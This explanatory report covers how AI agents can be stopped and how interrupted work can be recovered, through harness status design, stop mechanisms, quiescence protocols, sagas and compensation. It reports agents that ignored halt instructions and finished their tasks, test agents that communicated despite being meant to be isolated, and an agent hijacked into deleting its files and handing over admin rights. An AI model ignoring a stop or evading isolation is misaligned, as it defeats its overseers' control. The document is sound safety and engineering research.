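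Idempotency keys prevent duplicate actions only where the service recognises them. In the main test by Sah and colleagues, 3 of 12 services recognised them, and those 3 produced no duplicates. Keys on individual calls also did badly when a fault interrupted a change with several parts, because preventing one part from being repeated doesn't complete the others.

Resuming the agent does not replace these protections. In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) tested five frameworks that save an agent's progress so that it can continue after an interruption. After a forced kill, LangGraph reran some work it had already recorded as done. CrewAI also repeated completed steps, contrary to its documentation. A record of finished work prevents duplicates only if the program that resumes the task checks it.

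### A harness that reported an abort too early

The most detailed study of these statuses in a working harness is *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, November 2026). It sets out 30 design decisions as "cards", each listing the options, a rule that should always hold, the cases that break it and a test. Joshi developed the cards mainly while building a desktop harness called Crewroom. Most of the tests used a scripted stand-in for the model, which can produce any reply or failure on demand. Of the 83 clauses in the rules, Joshi marked 56 as tested, 12 as believed, and 15 as unresolved or false in Crewroom.

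Card T2 requires every call that the person saw start to appear exactly once as finished, failed or not run. Every call the model issued must also have exactly one result, matched by an identification number. The numbers matter because calls can run in parallel. A harness that closes entries in the order they opened would mark the wrong call as done if the second call finished first. Crewroom passed this item.

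Card S1 requires the harness to log any call with side effects before running it. After a crash, the harness must either give each call its real result or a substitute reading "outcome unknown, check before repeating", or refuse to continue until a person resolves the doubt. Joshi started a 30-second command, killed the harness after 4 seconds and resumed the session. In all three runs, the command had stopped when the harness was killed, and the model received the warning. Crewroom gives the same warning for calls that never started, which causes some needless checking but doesn't encourage duplicate calls. It also hands log entries to the operating system without forcing them onto the disk, so a power cut could lose the latest ones.

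Card S2 covers a deliberate stop. No new tool call or model request may start, open approval requests must close, helper agents must stop, the model must later receive only true statements about what happened, and the harness must exit properly. Joshi tested this by pressing Ctrl-C, the usual keyboard interrupt, 4 seconds into a 30-second command. In all three runs, Crewroom immediately reported the command as "aborted before completion", but the command kept running and finished its side effect, and Crewroom exited about 30 seconds later with a code that conventionally means success.

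Someone who believed the message could have repeated an action that was about to complete. The sudden kill left a more accurate record. In one run, a timeout caused a similar error. Crewroom reported that a command had "timed out after 3s", but the command kept running and completed its side effect.

The wording of such messages matters because the harness has to reduce many situations to a few labels. Joshi lists 13 ways in which a call can end. They fit the five statuses as follows:

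| Status | Endings in Joshi's list |
|---|---|
| Finished | The tool ran |
| Failed | The tool ran and reported an error |
| Not run | A malformed call; a refusal by a spending or time limit, an extension, the current mode, a built-in guard or a permission rule; an approval request closed without an answer; a model reply lost before the call started |
| Not run, or only a read | A call discarded because the model's reply is being retried |
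| Not run, or partly run | An interruption, either before the call started or while the tool was running |
| Still running | None |
| Unknown outcome | A crash before the harness recorded the result |

Crewroom's list of endings groups a tool call that never began with one that someone aborted halfway, and the person sees "Didn't run" for both. Only the call that never began is safe to repeat without checking. The list has no ending for a command that is still running, because Crewroom is meant to move long commands to the background and track them separately.

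Joshi, the study's only author, wrote and scored the checklist and tested mainly one harness. By that scoring, 11 of 30 items held, 14 did not and 5 went untested. The stop test used a mode that takes a single instruction and exits. Crewroom is a private application, and Joshi hasn't published the test scripts. Joshi also tried ten other harnesses by hand but didn't record their versions. The study therefore shows that a harness can report an abort while the action goes ahead, but not how common this is. Codex's newer warning about aborted commands suggests that Crewroom isn't the only harness where an aborted action might still go ahead.

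### What a transcript can leave out

A transcript lists requests and results, which is not the same as a list of everything that changed. Even an accurate one can omit the following:

- Child processes. A command can start other programs that outlive it. In 15 of Joshi's 88 single-instruction runs, processes started by tools were still alive one second after the harness exited. Joshi didn't measure how long they lasted.
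- Locks. A lock is a marker that tells other programs to keep away from a file or a database. Joshi notes that killing a run just after it has taken its lock can leave the lock in place and the command running.
- Temporary settings. An agent may silence an alert before a change and plan to restore it afterwards. The transcript contains the silencing, but the person has to notice that the restoring step is missing.
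- Queued jobs. A result such as "accepted" may mean only that a queue has taken the job, which can then run after the agent has stopped.
- Half-applied schema changes. A schema is the structure of a database. Changing it can take several steps, such as adding a column and then filling it in for each row. Some databases cancel the whole change if a step fails, while others keep the steps already done.
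- Hidden retries. The library that sends a request may repeat it without telling the model. When Li added up to three such retries, the share of episodes with exactly one effect fell from 72% to 50%.

A tool call that performs many actions also makes it harder to tell what was finished. A coding agent might write a short program that issues 200 refunds and run it with a single command. If the agent stops during that command, the harness's record contains one call with an unknown outcome, and the person has to check the payment service's records to find out which refunds were issued.

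### The inventory of a refund job

Suppose a company has charged 200 customers £120 each instead of £80 because a price setting was wrong. It tells an agent to refund each customer £40 through Stripe, send each an email and then correct the setting. The agent makes a separate tool call for each refund and each email. It stops with 120 refunds confirmed, one timed out and 79 not attempted. It has sent 100 emails, all to customers with confirmed refunds, and has not changed the setting.

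These totals don't show who still needs what, so the inventory should go customer by customer:

| Customers | Refund | Email | Money sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Finished | Finished | £4,000 |
| 20 | Finished | Not run | £800 |
| 1 | Unknown outcome | Not run | £0 or £40 |
| 79 | Not run | Not run | £0 |

The company has sent £4,800 or £4,840 of the £8,000 it owes. That leaves £3,200 or £3,160 to pay.

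Suppose someone runs the whole batch again. The second run sends another £8,000, of which £4,800 goes to the 120 customers who already have their refunds. If the timed-out refund also went through, the duplicates come to £4,840. The company has paid at least £12,800 to settle a debt of £8,000, and 100 customers have received the same email twice.

Stripe would not necessarily prevent a duplicate refund. Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments* allows several refunds on one payment as long as they don't exceed the original amount. Each customer paid £120, so a second £40 refund is within the limit. If the original payments had been only £40, Stripe would have rejected the duplicates. The original idempotency keys would also have prevented them, but only if the new run reused those keys before Stripe deleted them. A new run might well generate new keys, and if the agent stopped on a Friday evening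 and someone reran the job on Monday morning, Stripe might already have deleted the old ones.

For the timed-out refund, the person can search Stripe for a refund on that customer's payment. If there is one, the request went through, but if there isn't, the person can't be sure it failed until the original request can no longer take effect. Only one £40 refund is in doubt here. If the agent had been sending refunds ten at a time, up to ten, worth £400 in total, could have had unknown outcomes when it stopped.

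Some of the finished items also need checking. Stripe's *The Refund object* lists five refund statuses, including "pending" and "failed". A card refund stays pending if the company's Stripe balance is too low. It can fail later if the customer's bank can't process it, and the money can take up to 30 days to come back. A confirmation that Stripe created the refund therefore doesn't prove the customer has the money. Similarly, the 100 emails may only have reached the company's mail server. Stripe can also send its own refund emails, so some of the 20 customers still waiting for the agent's message may already know about their refund.

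The setting has the simplest status, "not run", but it is probably the most urgent item because the website is still overcharging people. At five orders an hour, a twelve-hour delay would add 60 customers to the original 200 and £2,400 to the refunds the company owes.

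## Stopping an agent without leaving work running or systems unsafe

When the refund agent stopped, the website went on overcharging customers. The shop was not in a safe state, in which a stopped system causes no further harm while a person decides what to do. A harness can often halt an agent within seconds, but reaching a safe state can take longer and sometimes requires more work from a person.

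Machinery engineers have long distinguished between cutting a machine's power and making it safe. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) compares how law and engineering deal with stopping escalators, chemical plants, trains and AI agents. For machines, the international standard IEC 60204-1 defines three categories of stop. A category 0 stop removes the power immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to rest under control and then removes the power. A category 2 stop is also controlled but leaves the power on. Cutting the power immediately is not always the quickest way to make a machine safe. A heavy grinding wheel, for example, will coast until friction stops it, whereas in a category 1 stop the motor can brake it first.

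An abrupt stop can also cause the harm it is meant to prevent. A running chemical plant keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control, and a sudden halt can set off a runaway reaction or release toxic gas. Engineers therefore fix the order of shutdown in advance and add several layers of protection. First, an operator responds to an alarm. If that isn't enough, an automatic system of sensors and valves takes the plant to a defined safe state once a measurement crosses a threshold. Relief valves and physical containment back up the automatic system in case it fails too. Plants are also commonly designed so that a loss of power or signal moves the process towards the safe state.

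A stopped system also has to stay stopped. In July 2013 an unattended oil train rolled away and derailed in the centre of Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, causing a fire and explosions that killed 47 people. Perez points out that Canadian and American regulators responded with rules about securing a train after it has stopped, not about the decision to stop it. A scheduled job that restarts a stopped agent's work overnight poses a similar problem.

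An agent's task changes from one run to the next, so someone has to work out what counts as a safe state for each task, preferably before it starts. The designers of an industrial plant can do this once, because the plant does much the same thing every day.

### Three moments at which to stop

An immediate stop kills the running command or connection. It is the right choice when every further second does serious harm, for instance if the agent is refunding £400 instead of £40 or seems to be under an attacker's control. However, it leaves the outcome of any call in progress unknown, and the command may keep running after the stop, as one did in Joshi's test.

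A stop at the next step boundary lets the current call finish and blocks the next one. This suits most ordinary interruptions because the record stays clear. In the refund job, the outcome of every call made would be known, although one customer might have a refund without an email. This kind of stop works badly when a single call issues all 200 refunds, because the next boundary comes after the last refund.

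Some steps are safe only in pairs, such as silencing an alert and restoring it, or taking money from one account and adding it to another. It can be better to finish the pair before stopping if the remaining step is short and well understood, and the reason for the stop doesn't cast doubt on it.

Suppose an agent has taken an online shop offline to change its database, and each minute offline costs £100 in sales. The agent needs two more minutes to finish, and nobody else can take over for half an hour. Finishing would cost £200, while stopping now would cost about £3,000. If a mistake in the last step would cost £20,000 to repair, finishing is cheaper on average when the chance of a mistake is below 14%. The chance may well be higher than that if the agent has just misread its instructions.

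If people no longer trust the agent, something else should carry out the restoring step. A developer can write that step in advance and have the harness run it. Another option is to leave the agent running with permission for that step only. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) lists narrowing the agent's permissions as one of six kinds of interruption, along with pausing, escalating to a person, modifying the action, deferring it and rolling it back. Tallam has measured the core of such a policy system but has not yet tested the whole design with a live agent.

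### Asking an agent to stop

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested the simplest way to stop an agent, which is to tell it to stop. An agent logged in to a server and ran a harmless health check of disk space, memory, load and the busiest processes. After its first or second command, it received a notice that the operation had been halted and that it should issue no more commands and return control to the operator. The notice came either at the end of a command's output, where a server could place it, or as a message in the conversation. In a repeat of the experiment, it came only in the output, after the second command.

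| Test | Model | Where the halt appeared | Agent mentioned it | Agent stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | Command output | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Original | GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | Conversation | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Repeat | GPT-4o-mini | Command output | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Repeat | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Command output | 19 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

In the original test, the agents ran about two and a half more commands on average after the halt, essentially the rest of the check. Those that noticed the halt tended to finish the work and then mention the halt in their summary.

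These rates are weak evidence about current agents. The two OpenAI models date from 2024 and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 2025, so all three were old when the experiment appeared in June 2026. The task was also harmless, and an agent with two read-only commands left may be more likely to ignore a halt than one that is deleting records. Still, Gemini differed so much from the other two models that compliance can't be assumed for an untested model.

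An agent also has good reason to ignore a halt instruction that appears in a command's output. Attackers plant instructions there, and an agent that obeys them all is easy to hijack. Perez cites an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator privileges to a stranger who had only changed his display name to match the owner's. A stop command therefore needs authentication by something other than the agent.

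Munirathinam then moved the decision to stop from the agent to the harness. A small program scanned every tool result for the halt notice and ended the loop as soon as it found one. In tests with six models on a simulated task, the program stopped all 120 runs with a halt notice and none of the 60 without one. When the same models were only asked to stop, they did so in 28 of 120 runs, 20 of which were Gemini's.

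The design guaranteed the perfect score, because the model could not affect whether the agent stopped. The score is still good evidence that the program worked, and the comparison strongly supports enforcing stops outside the model. But the program read only completed tool results, so every stop came between steps, and the test didn't cover stopping a call that was still running.

*Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a central system that OpenAI uses to enforce stops in its own frontier work. The system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. An agent that makes a tool call every five seconds could make seven more calls in that time. The 35-second limit applies only to the model's output, not to programs the agent has already started. OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access, which should limit what those programs can reach.

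### Where a stop can act

Perez identifies six places where somebody can stop a running agent. A stop at any one of them leaves something else active.

| What someone stops | What can remain active | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Tool calls already issued | The model provider |
| Access to a tool or service | The agent, which may retry or find another route | The company using the agent |
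| The server running the harness | The model and earlier tool calls; the harness can also start again elsewhere | The company using the agent, or its cloud provider |
| The servers running the model | The harness and earlier tool calls | The model provider |
| The processors beneath the model | The harness and earlier tool calls | The chip maker or a regulator |
| The electricity supply | Work on outside systems, while the local logs may be damaged | The utility or data centre |

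The list isn't exhaustive. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated from one another during a test communicated through a shared store of software components. Cutting that channel would have been another way to intervene.

The most useful way to stop an agent is often to cut off its access to the services it uses. The harness and the services are ordinary software, so revoking a password or closing an account works whatever the model writes next. Revoking access can also make it harder to return systems to a safe state, because the script that would restore a silenced alert may need the same password. A company that plans to revoke an agent's access should give its recovery tools separate credentials.

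Cutting the power to stop an agent is often the worst option for the person taking over. If the agent was issuing refunds, for example, the payment service still has the requests it received, but the log of what the agent sent may be corrupt. The person may then be unable to tell whether refunds the log had listed as finished went through.

No single party controls all six places. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list interruptibility as one of ten principles for managing the risks of agents, and conclude that responsibility is spread across developers, deployers, cloud providers and open-source projects. A company using an agent can usually stop its own harness and revoke its own credentials, but it needs other firms to confirm what has happened on their systems.

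### Bringing delegated work to rest

An agent can pass work to other agents, queues and scheduled jobs, which makes it harder to tell when everything has stopped. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that reserves something with an outside provider and places a message in a queue. Its controller then receives confirmation that the task is cancelled, revokes the agent's access token and sees the agent's process exit. The cancellation, revocation and exit are all real, but the queue has already accepted the message, and another worker can still use it to turn the reservation into a completed transaction.

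Zhu and Wang's aim is what they call root-scoped quiescence. The "root" is the original authorisation from which all the delegated permissions derive. The work is quiescent when nothing can take effect under that authorisation any more. Their protocol has five main steps:

1. Freeze new authority. A central ledger permanently records that the current version of the authorisation has ended. From then on, nobody can issue new credentials or delegate new work under it.
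2. Block old authority where it takes effect. Each service, such as a payment provider or a database, installs a "fence". After that point it refuses any action that relies on the old version, even one that was scheduled before the stop.
3. Trace outstanding work. Each service lists everything that could still carry the old authority, including queued messages, timers, delegated credentials and reservations. It then establishes whether each item is closed, took effect before the fence, has moved to another valid authorisation, or is unknown.
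4. Match the handoffs. One service may report an empty queue just before it sends a job, and another may report an empty queue just before the job arrives. Both reports are true, yet the job is live. The protocol therefore matches every recorded transfer with a recorded receipt.
5. Certify the result or report doubt. The outcome is "quiescent" only if every required service has reported and all transfers match. Known live work gives "not quiescent", and missing or conflicting evidence gives "indeterminate". A timeout never counts as success.

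The fourth step matters because checking each service separately can give a false all-clear. The fifth guards against premature reports like the one from Joshi's harness.

The protocol also avoids stopping work that has another valid reason to continue. For each piece of work, it records the smallest sets of authorisations that would be enough to let it run. If a shared worker can act under either A or B, its record is {{A}, {B}}. When A ends, the worker may continue only after an explicit switch to B. If the work needs both, its record is {{A, B}}, and it must stop when A ends. Shutting down everything connected to A would be simpler but would also interrupt legitimate work for B.

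Zhu and Wang ran 17 simulated cases without real service providers, and all 17 ended as expected. A late action still took effect in two runs that only cancelled the task and in one that only froze new authority. It failed in two runs that also used fences, which block actions at the receiving service, in one where the system had restarted, and in one with an outdated process still running. These results support the main claim that cancellation isn't enough without a block at the receiving service, but they don't show that commercial services would cooperate. If a service offers no reliable status query, expiry, fence or final receipt, the protocol cannot certify it, and the answer remains "indeterminate".

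A system can be quiescent without being in a safe state. A certificate for the refund job would mean that no further refund could go out under the old authorisation, but 79 customers would still be waiting for payment and the price would still be wrong.

Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, proposes a less formal procedure, mainly for environments in which researchers test agents. The environment records all the work each agent starts, delegates or schedules. To stop the agents, a controller uses this record to cancel running and pending tasks, disable schedules, revoke access and disable saved instructions that could restart the work. An independent checker then looks for remaining processes, tasks and permissions. The agents must not be able to change the records or the shutdown controls. Industrial plants have faced a similar threat. In 2017, investigators found malware in a Saudi petrochemical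 plant designed to reprogram the plant's safety controllers.

Lu's most important point is that stopping an agent can trigger new work, because a program may launch a task when the agent's regular signal stops. The controller has to disable that trigger before stopping the agent. If a service must keep running, a trusted replacement has to take over first.

This conflicts with the need to stop quickly in an emergency. Lu would leave verification until after an urgent stop, but disabling a trigger can't wait until then. The best solution is probably to record such triggers when the agent creates them, so that the controller can disable them in moments. Lu doesn't report testing the procedure, and acknowledges that incomplete records could make a shutdown interrupt unrelated tasks.

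### How often anything stops a harmful system

Perez also examined how harmful AI systems have stopped in practice, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. The May 2026 version contained 1,480 incidents. Perez used 80 to develop the method and had two AI systems, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400. Excluding 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm left 1,213.

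Nothing stopped the system in 972 of these 1,213 cases, about 80%. In the other 241, companies withdrew a system in 76 cases, government agencies ordered a halt in 58, courts did so in 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off access in 34. An automatic technical cutoff worked in only 32.

The 80% figure doesn't mean that four in five attempts to stop an AI system fail. Many harms were over before anyone could have intervened, and Perez didn't count a product withdrawal after a completed harm as a stop. The 972 include a fatal 2016 crash involving Tesla's Autopilot. The catalogue also misses many cases in which someone stopped a system early and nothing newsworthy happened.

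The classifications are uncertain too. The two AI systems agreed on what had stopped the system involved, if anything, in about 80% of incidents, and on whether a stop had been feasible in about 60%. Perez settled disagreements by rules fixed in advance and personally decided the disputed cases involving agents or physical harm. In a check of 24 mostly difficult cases on which both AI systems had agreed, Perez changed the classification of five.

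The evidence on software agents is thin. Only 120 incidents involved systems that acted over several steps with little supervision, and something stopped 32% of them. In 35 incidents with such systems, a stop was possible in principle but nobody had provided for it. The missing element was technical in 30 of the 35, whereas across all types of AI it was usually legal authority (506 of 632). But 23 of those 30 involved vehicles or robots, and only six involved software agents. The study doesn't record whether the systems that stopped were left in a safe state.

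### What the law requires

Perez's survey of forty AI laws, standards and company policies found seven with a binding requirement about stopping. Thirteen of the forty are similar American laws on companion chatbots, and counting those as one would give seven out of 28. Only three of the seven provide for stopping a system in operation: the EU AI Act, a Korean law on information technology and Vietnam's AI law. None of the forty specifies the order of steps in a stop, and none gives a full account of what to preserve or when operation may resume.

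The EU AI Act comes closest to recognising that a halt can be unsafe. Article 14(4)(e) covers high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes many systems used in hiring and credit decisions. The company that supplies such a system must build it so that the people overseeing it can interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that "allows the system to come to a halt in a safe state".

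The Act doesn't define a safe state. For a system that only ranks job applicants, stopping the rankings may be enough. For an agent that also rejects applicants and cancels interviews, whether stopping is enough depends on which messages have gone out and which are still queued. The provision also appears to treat safety as a property of the AI system, although much of the danger may lie in the other systems that the AI has changed. No public authority can order the use of the stop button. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to suspend it if the organisation has reason to think there is a risk, but doesn't explain how to do so safely.

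These requirements don't apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* implementation timeline, updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's third annex, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Legislators postponed them partly because technical standards were late. By October 2026, only one of those standards, on quality management, had appeared. The others could still clarify what a safe halt means in practice.

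California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the U.S. Congress in July 2026, would require developers to preserve the model and its operating data when a stop is ordered. Neither bill specifies the order in which to shut things down.

### When the fallback causes the harm

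Rules for automated driving are more specific. UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane without continuous supervision by the driver. When such a system needs to return control, it issues a "transition demand" and keeps driving while it waits for the driver. If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", normally no sooner than ten seconds after the demand. It switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, generally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared. From 60 kilometres an hour, stopping takes at least four seconds and about 35 metres at that limit. After a severe failure, the manoeuvre can begin at once.

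The autopilot on Air France 447, by contrast, disconnected at once. A software agent could follow the driving model by asking for help while keeping a website on a maintenance page. If nobody answered within ten minutes, the harness could apply a fallback that a developer had chosen beforehand. This depends on the fallback being suitable for the system's actual situation.

An automated pullover can cause harm if the software misclassifies what has happened, as it did in a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side collision, after which it was programmed to pull over out of traffic. The car moved off with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet, reaching roughly 7 miles an hour. She survived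 with serious injuries. The following month Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed their software to keep them stationary after a similar crash.

The car pulled over as designed, which is often safer than blocking a traffic lane, but the manoeuvre failed because the software had misread the situation. Automatic clean-up after an agent stops can fail in the same way. A script that deletes temporary files or restores a saved database can destroy good work if the agent stopped at a point the developer didn't expect. While important outcomes are unknown, a fallback that blocks further changes is usually safer than one that makes more. For the overcharging website, that could mean closing the checkout until someone has looked at the prices, at the cost of a few hours' sales.

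## Reversing, compensating or completing partial work

Once the shop has closed its checkout, someone has to decide what to do about the half-finished refund job. The agent had refunded 120 of the 200 customers, emailed 100 of them and left one more refund in doubt. The shop can finish the job, which engineers call forward recovery, or undo what the agent did, which they call backward recovery.

Undoing an action can mean restoring a system exactly to its earlier state, such as by reloading a saved copy of a file. It can also mean compensating for the action with a new one that offsets it without erasing it, such as refunding a payment. A task inside a single database usually allows restoration, but a task that spans several companies' services mostly allows only compensation.

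### Why several services can't cancel a task together

A database can cancel a group of changes because it controls all of them. A program opens a transaction, makes its changes and then either commits them, which makes them permanent, or aborts, which removes them all. Other users normally don't see the changes before the commit, so they don't act on data that might be removed.

The refund job involves a payment service, an email service and the shop's own website. Each keeps its own data and makes its part of the job permanent straight away. According to Microsoft's *Saga distributed transactions pattern*, a guide for software designers, the guarantees of a single database don't directly apply across several independently managed ones.

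Two-phase commit can coordinate changes across separate databases. A coordinator asks each database to prepare its change and confirm that it can commit, then orders the commit only when all have confirmed. A database that has confirmed must wait for the order, even if the coordinator has crashed. Chang and Geng (2025) decided against the method in *SagaLLM*, a framework for teams of agents, because of the extra coordination and the risk of blocked agents. Two-phase commit also needs every service to take part, and an email provider is unlikely to hold a message while it waits for a payment company.

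### Sagas and the order of compensation

In 1987 the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed an alternative, which they called a saga. The designer splits a long task into steps T1 to Tn, each small enough for one service to complete or cancel as a whole. Each step has a compensation, C1 to Cn. If every step succeeds, the system runs

T1, T2, ..., Tn.

If step k + 1 fails after k steps have succeeded, it runs

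T1, T2, ..., Tk, Ck, ..., C2, C1.

In Chang and Geng's example of a trip, T1 books a flight to Berlin, T2 a hotel there, T3 a train to Cologne, T4 a hotel in Cologne and T5 the flight home. If the Cologne hotel is full, T4 fails, and the system cancels the train, then the Berlin hotel, then the flight to Berlin. T4 needs no compensation as long as it failed without booking anything. If the hotel's reply was lost, someone has to find out whether the booking exists before the reversal is complete.

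Compensation runs in reverse order because later steps often depend on earlier ones. If a program opens an account and pays money into it, it has to take the money out before closing the account. The order matters less when steps don't depend on each other. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern* allows designers to run some compensations in parallel, or to start with the data most sensitive to inconsistency.

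Unlike a database transaction, a saga doesn't hide its partial results. *A Reversible Perspective on Petri Nets and Event Structures* (2023) points out that other people and programs can see these results and act on them before a reversal. A compensation therefore shouldn't simply restore the old data. Suppose a customer has £100 of store credit. A saga adds £40, and the customer then spends £30, leaving £110. If the saga fails and a program restores the saved balance of £100, the customer gets the £30 purchase for free. Subtracting £40 instead gives the correct balance of £70.

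Compensation can also leave losses behind. A hotel may charge a fee for a cancelled booking, and someone else may have taken the room by the time the traveller wants it back.

### The step after which only going forward makes sense

Some sagas contain a point of no return, which Microsoft calls the pivot. Until the pivot succeeds, the system can compensate for every completed step. After that, it can reach a consistent result only by completing the remaining steps, so a designer should make those steps safe to repeat until they succeed.

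In an online order, for example, the shop reserves the goods, charges the card, hands the parcel to a courier and emails a tracking number. If the card payment fails, the shop can release the goods. If the tracking email fails, the shop should send it again rather than recall the parcel. Handing over the parcel is the pivot, even though the shop could get it back with enough effort.

Even before the pivot, undoing completed steps isn't always right. Microsoft treats compensation as a last resort, after retries and alternatives. If a traveller has booked three flights and the chosen hotel is full, booking another hotel is usually better than cancelling the flights, and the traveller should make that choice. Microsoft recommends pausing for a person whenever the decision is ambiguous or high-impact.

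### Repairing the refund job both ways

The shop should correct the price setting immediately, because this doesn't depend on any of the refunds and the checkout can't reopen without it. The shop should then deal with the refund whose outcome is unknown before the other payments, because sending it again could pay the customer twice, and reclaiming it could take £40 that the customer never received.

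The shop can usually settle it by finding the refund in Stripe's records or, while the original idempotency key is still valid, by repeating the request with that key. Only this customer has to wait, since the other 79 refunds don't depend on the answer.

The two repairs then look like this:

| | Complete the job | Reverse the job |
|---|---|---|
| Payments needed | 79 or 80 refunds, worth £3,160 or £3,200 | 120 or 121 new charges, worth £4,800 or £4,840 |
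| Emails needed | 100 refund notices | 120 or 121 notices of a new charge, 100 of which contradict an earlier email |
| What each customer has paid in the end | £80, the correct price | £120, the wrong price |

As the job stands, completing it is clearly better than reversing it. The refunds compensate customers for a pricing mistake, so reversing them would bring the mistake back. Reversal would also be harder, because a new charge normally needs the customer's agreement, some cards will have expired, and some customers will dispute the charge with their bank.

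The choice is harder if the refunds were wrong. Suppose the finance team discovers that £120 was the right price all along, so the company owed nobody anything. If only the money mattered, reclaiming the £4,800 would make sense. But the company has already emailed 100 customers to confirm their refunds. A second email can correct the first but can't make anyone forget it, and some customers will have spent the money, so the first email was the pivot, the step after which the refunds could no longer be fully undone.

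That leaves the 20 customers who received a refund but no email. The company could reclaim at most £800 from them, or £840 if the uncertain refund went through, but doing so would take about 20 awkward conversations. Many companies would write the money off. The company needs to do nothing for the 79 customers who received neither a refund nor an email, unless the emails promised a refund to everyone who paid £120. If they did, the company has publicly committed itself to the whole £8,000.

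It therefore makes sense to treat this job as 200 short sagas, each with one refund and one email, rather than one saga with 400 steps, because one customer's failed refund is no reason to reverse anyone else's.

### Undo lists for agents

A saga needs someone to write the compensations. Designers of ordinary software can do this because they know the steps in advance, but an agent chooses its steps as it goes. It is more practical for a developer to attach a compensation to each tool, and have the undo list built as the agent works, than to anticipate every path the agent might take.

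*Rollback on Failures*, from Restate, a company that sells software for running long tasks reliably, gives a short example of an agent booking a hotel. The hotel tool adds "cancel hotel" to a list before it makes the booking. If a later step fails permanently, the program runs the list in reverse order. This order ensures that any booking has a cancellation on the list, even if the reply to the booking request is lost. The program may then try to cancel a booking that was never made, so Restate tells developers to write compensations (the steps that undo earlier actions) that tolerate a missing booking. The list alone wouldn't catch a delayed booking, which could arrive after its own cancellation.

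SagaLLM gives the model a larger role. A model drafts an itinerary, the user approves it, and the framework turns it into a series of bookings with matching cancellations. The framework also records which steps depend on which, so that it can find the bookings a failure affects. Chang and Geng had good reason to keep these records outside the model's memory. In a test from March 2025, Claude 3.7 rescheduled a family dinner after a flight delay, and its new plan left the oven unattended, which an explicit rule forbade. The test involved no real bookings, and current models are much stronger.

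*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) moves most of the recovery into ordinary software. RAC logs every tool call. When one fails, it retries if the fault looks temporary, then asks a model for an alternative tool. If neither works, it goes through the log backwards, runs the compensation for each completed action and adds a report to the agent's conversation. A developer can specify the compensations, or the maker of a tool can include them in its description, such as by pairing "book flight" with "cancel flight". If neither has done so, RAC asks a model to find them.

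Perera and colleagues compared RAC with SagaLLM and with two agents built on the LangGraph framework, one of which also had written instructions on recovery. On a set of telecom support tasks, an agent counted as successful if it either solved the problem or passed it to a human without leaving side effects. SagaLLM succeeded in 100% of cases and RAC in 99%, compared with 45% for the plain LangGraph agent. But SagaLLM fully completed only 2% of the tasks, so it must have passed nearly all of them to a human. RAC completed 99%, but it used 176,000 tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) per task, compared with 100,000 for SagaLLM.

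On five planning problems, SagaLLM used 52,000 to 250,000 tokens and RAC used 9,000 to 33,000. The plain LangGraph agent also solved all five, usually with fewer tokens than RAC. These problems described the possible failures in advance, so a separate recovery system had little to do.

Perera and colleagues then added three problems with failures that the instructions didn't mention. They ran each problem three times with Gemini 2.5 Flash and three times with the stronger GPT-5.4. The table gives the number of successful runs out of three.

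| Failure | Model | LangGraph | LangGraph with instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A machine breaks down temporarily | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| A machine breaks down permanently | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| The third of three flight bookings always fails | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

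The flight problem is the best test of compensation, because the agent has to cancel two successful bookings. RAC did best with the weaker model, though it recorded about 15 compensations where two would have been enough. With real airlines, each needless booking and cancellation could cost money. With GPT-5.4, every system failed every run, and Perera and colleagues suspect that the model invented facts. In these tests RAC relied on a model to identify the compensations and their inputs, so the reliability of its software depended on those answers.

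SagaLLM's weakness was replanning. In an extra run of the permanent-breakdown problem without a spending limit, it went through ten rounds of planning, used 5 million tokens and made 34,000 unnecessary compensations before it gave up. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to SagaLLM, because Perera and colleagues couldn't get its published code to work, received no reply from its developers and tested a version they had repaired themselves.

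The results moderately support keeping the log and the order of reversal outside the model. They don't show that RAC can reliably undo a long task, and three runs per problem are too few to rank the systems precisely.

### When a compensation fails

A compensation is an ordinary action, so it can fail, time out or have an unknown outcome. If an agent cancels the train and the hotel's cancellation service then goes down, the person takes over a half-finished reversal and needs to know the status of each compensation as well as each original step.

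Microsoft advises designers to record a reversal's progress, make each compensation safe to repeat, and resume a failed reversal from the point of failure. If repeated attempts fail, the system should alert a person and give the reason. The record should keep both the original action and its compensation. *Mnemosyne* (2026), a system for checking and repairing AI-generated workflows, always records a compensation as a new entry and never deletes the step it offsets.

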